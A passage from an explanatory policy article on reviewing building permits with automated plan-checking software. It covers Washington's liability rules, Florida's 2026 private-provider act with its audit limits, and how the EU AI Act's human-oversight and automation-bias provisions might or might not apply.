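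The city itself may be protected too. In *Taylor v. Stevens County* (1988), the Supreme Court of Washington held that a county was not liable for alleged negligence in administering its building code. The court wrote that the duty to comply with the code rests with builders, developers and permit applicants. Some Washington cities, including Snohomish, put this in their own codes. MRSC, which advises the state's local governments, explains that the owner of a defective building may have a claim against the contractor but generally can't sue the agency that issued the permit.

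These rules apply in Seattle, the Washington city whose trial supplied the error figures. Their purpose is sensible, since a city that had to pay for every missed fault might issue permits slowly or not at all. But they also mean that a department may never learn from a lawsuit that its second check has weakened, so it has to look for the problem itself.

In Florida, a plans reviewer who refuses a permit or asks for changes without giving a reason based on the code can face disciplinary action against their licence. Applicants deserve to know what is wrong with their drawings, but the rule also adds work for a reviewer overruling the software when it marks a plan as compliant. A department could reduce that work by having the software fill in the relevant code section.

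### Private reviewers in Florida

Florida has gone furthest in limiting the public second check. Under the Florida Legislature's *An act relating to building permits and inspections* (2026), an owner can hire a licensed engineer, architect or building code administrator as a private provider to review the plans in place of the city. For work in a single trade, such as wiring, plumbing or reroofing, the provider may use automated software to determine whether the plans comply.

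The provider then has to swear that they reviewed the plans themselves and that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, the plans comply. The act doesn't specify how much of the software's output they have to check first, and they would sign the same affidavit whether they measured everything again or only read a page of pass marks.

Once the provider has found the plans compliant, the local building official cannot review them for building code compliance. The official can still check other matters, such as local ordinances and flood rules, and whether the forms are complete. The new rules took effect on 1 July 2026 and cut the department's general deadline from 20 business days to ten (Berkey, 2026, *What Florida HB 803 (2026) Means for Municipalities, Counties, and Developers*). For single-trade work on a one- or two-family home, the deadline was already five. If the department misses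 the deadline, the permit counts as approved under the act.

The act isn't entirely consistent. Even when an engineer or architect puts a professional seal on the affidavit, another subsection lets the official reply with a list of plan features that break the code. The official would presumably have to review the plans to write that list.

The act also rules out the tests described above for these applications. A department may audit a provider only to confirm that the review took place and the paperwork is in order, not to repeat the review. It could therefore find every affidavit complete without learning how many plans were wrong. It normally can't audit the same provider more than four times a year, and it must give five business days' notice.

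In exchange, private providers have more to lose than public reviewers. They must carry professional liability insurance of at least $1 million per occurrence, or $2 million if the project costs more than $5 million, and they answer to their licensing board. The local government is immune from claims over their work. This liability could make providers more careful, as accountability for accuracy did with Skitka's students. The act prevents the most obvious conflict of interest by forbidding providers to review buildings that they or their firm designed. But another remains, because the owner or contractor chooses and pays the provider and usually wants a quick approval.

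The Florida Home Builders Association's *2026 Legislative Session Highlights* (2026) welcomes the ban on "duplicative review" because it shortens the wait for a permit. In *Florida HB 803*, the law firm Adams and Reese also expects much shorter waits, but adds that the act significantly reduces building departments' oversight authority. One careful review may well be enough for a water heater replacement, but the act's weakness is that it doesn't let a department re-review even a small random sample to find out.

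### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name, and its Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on the output, understand the system's limits, and disregard or reverse its results.

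In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say the Act appears to be the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They note that the company providing the system has the duty to enable awareness of the bias, but the organisation using it controls many of the causes, such as workload and training. They argue that both should share the duty, and warn that providers may treat it as a requirement to display a notice. Judging by the earlier experiments with reminders, a notice would probably achieve little.

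Proving a violation would also be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people make mistakes for many reasons, so a single wrong decision is rarely enough to show automation bias. They suggest that expert witnesses could examine working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. Time stamps can show that a reviewer approved a stair in two seconds, but not that a reviewer who spent two minutes was paying attention. Results from planted-error tests would be much better evidence, whether they helped or hurt the department's case.

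Article 14 probably doesn't apply to most plan-checking tools. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products or because the Act lists its purpose. The list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, doesn't mention building permits. The closest entries cover safety components in the operation of infrastructure such as roads and water supply, and decisions on who is eligible for essential public benefits and services.

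The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list of high-risk uses as exhaustive, and give unemployment support and social housing as examples under the entry on benefits. A permit to build a townhouse is not much like either. But the guidelines are only a draft, and a tool with additional functions could fall under another entry. The guidelines also say that a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk category just by requiring a person to review its results.

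Visa software is on the list, so an EU country that used a tool like the Home Office's to help examine applications would generally have to meet the requirements. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for listed systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.
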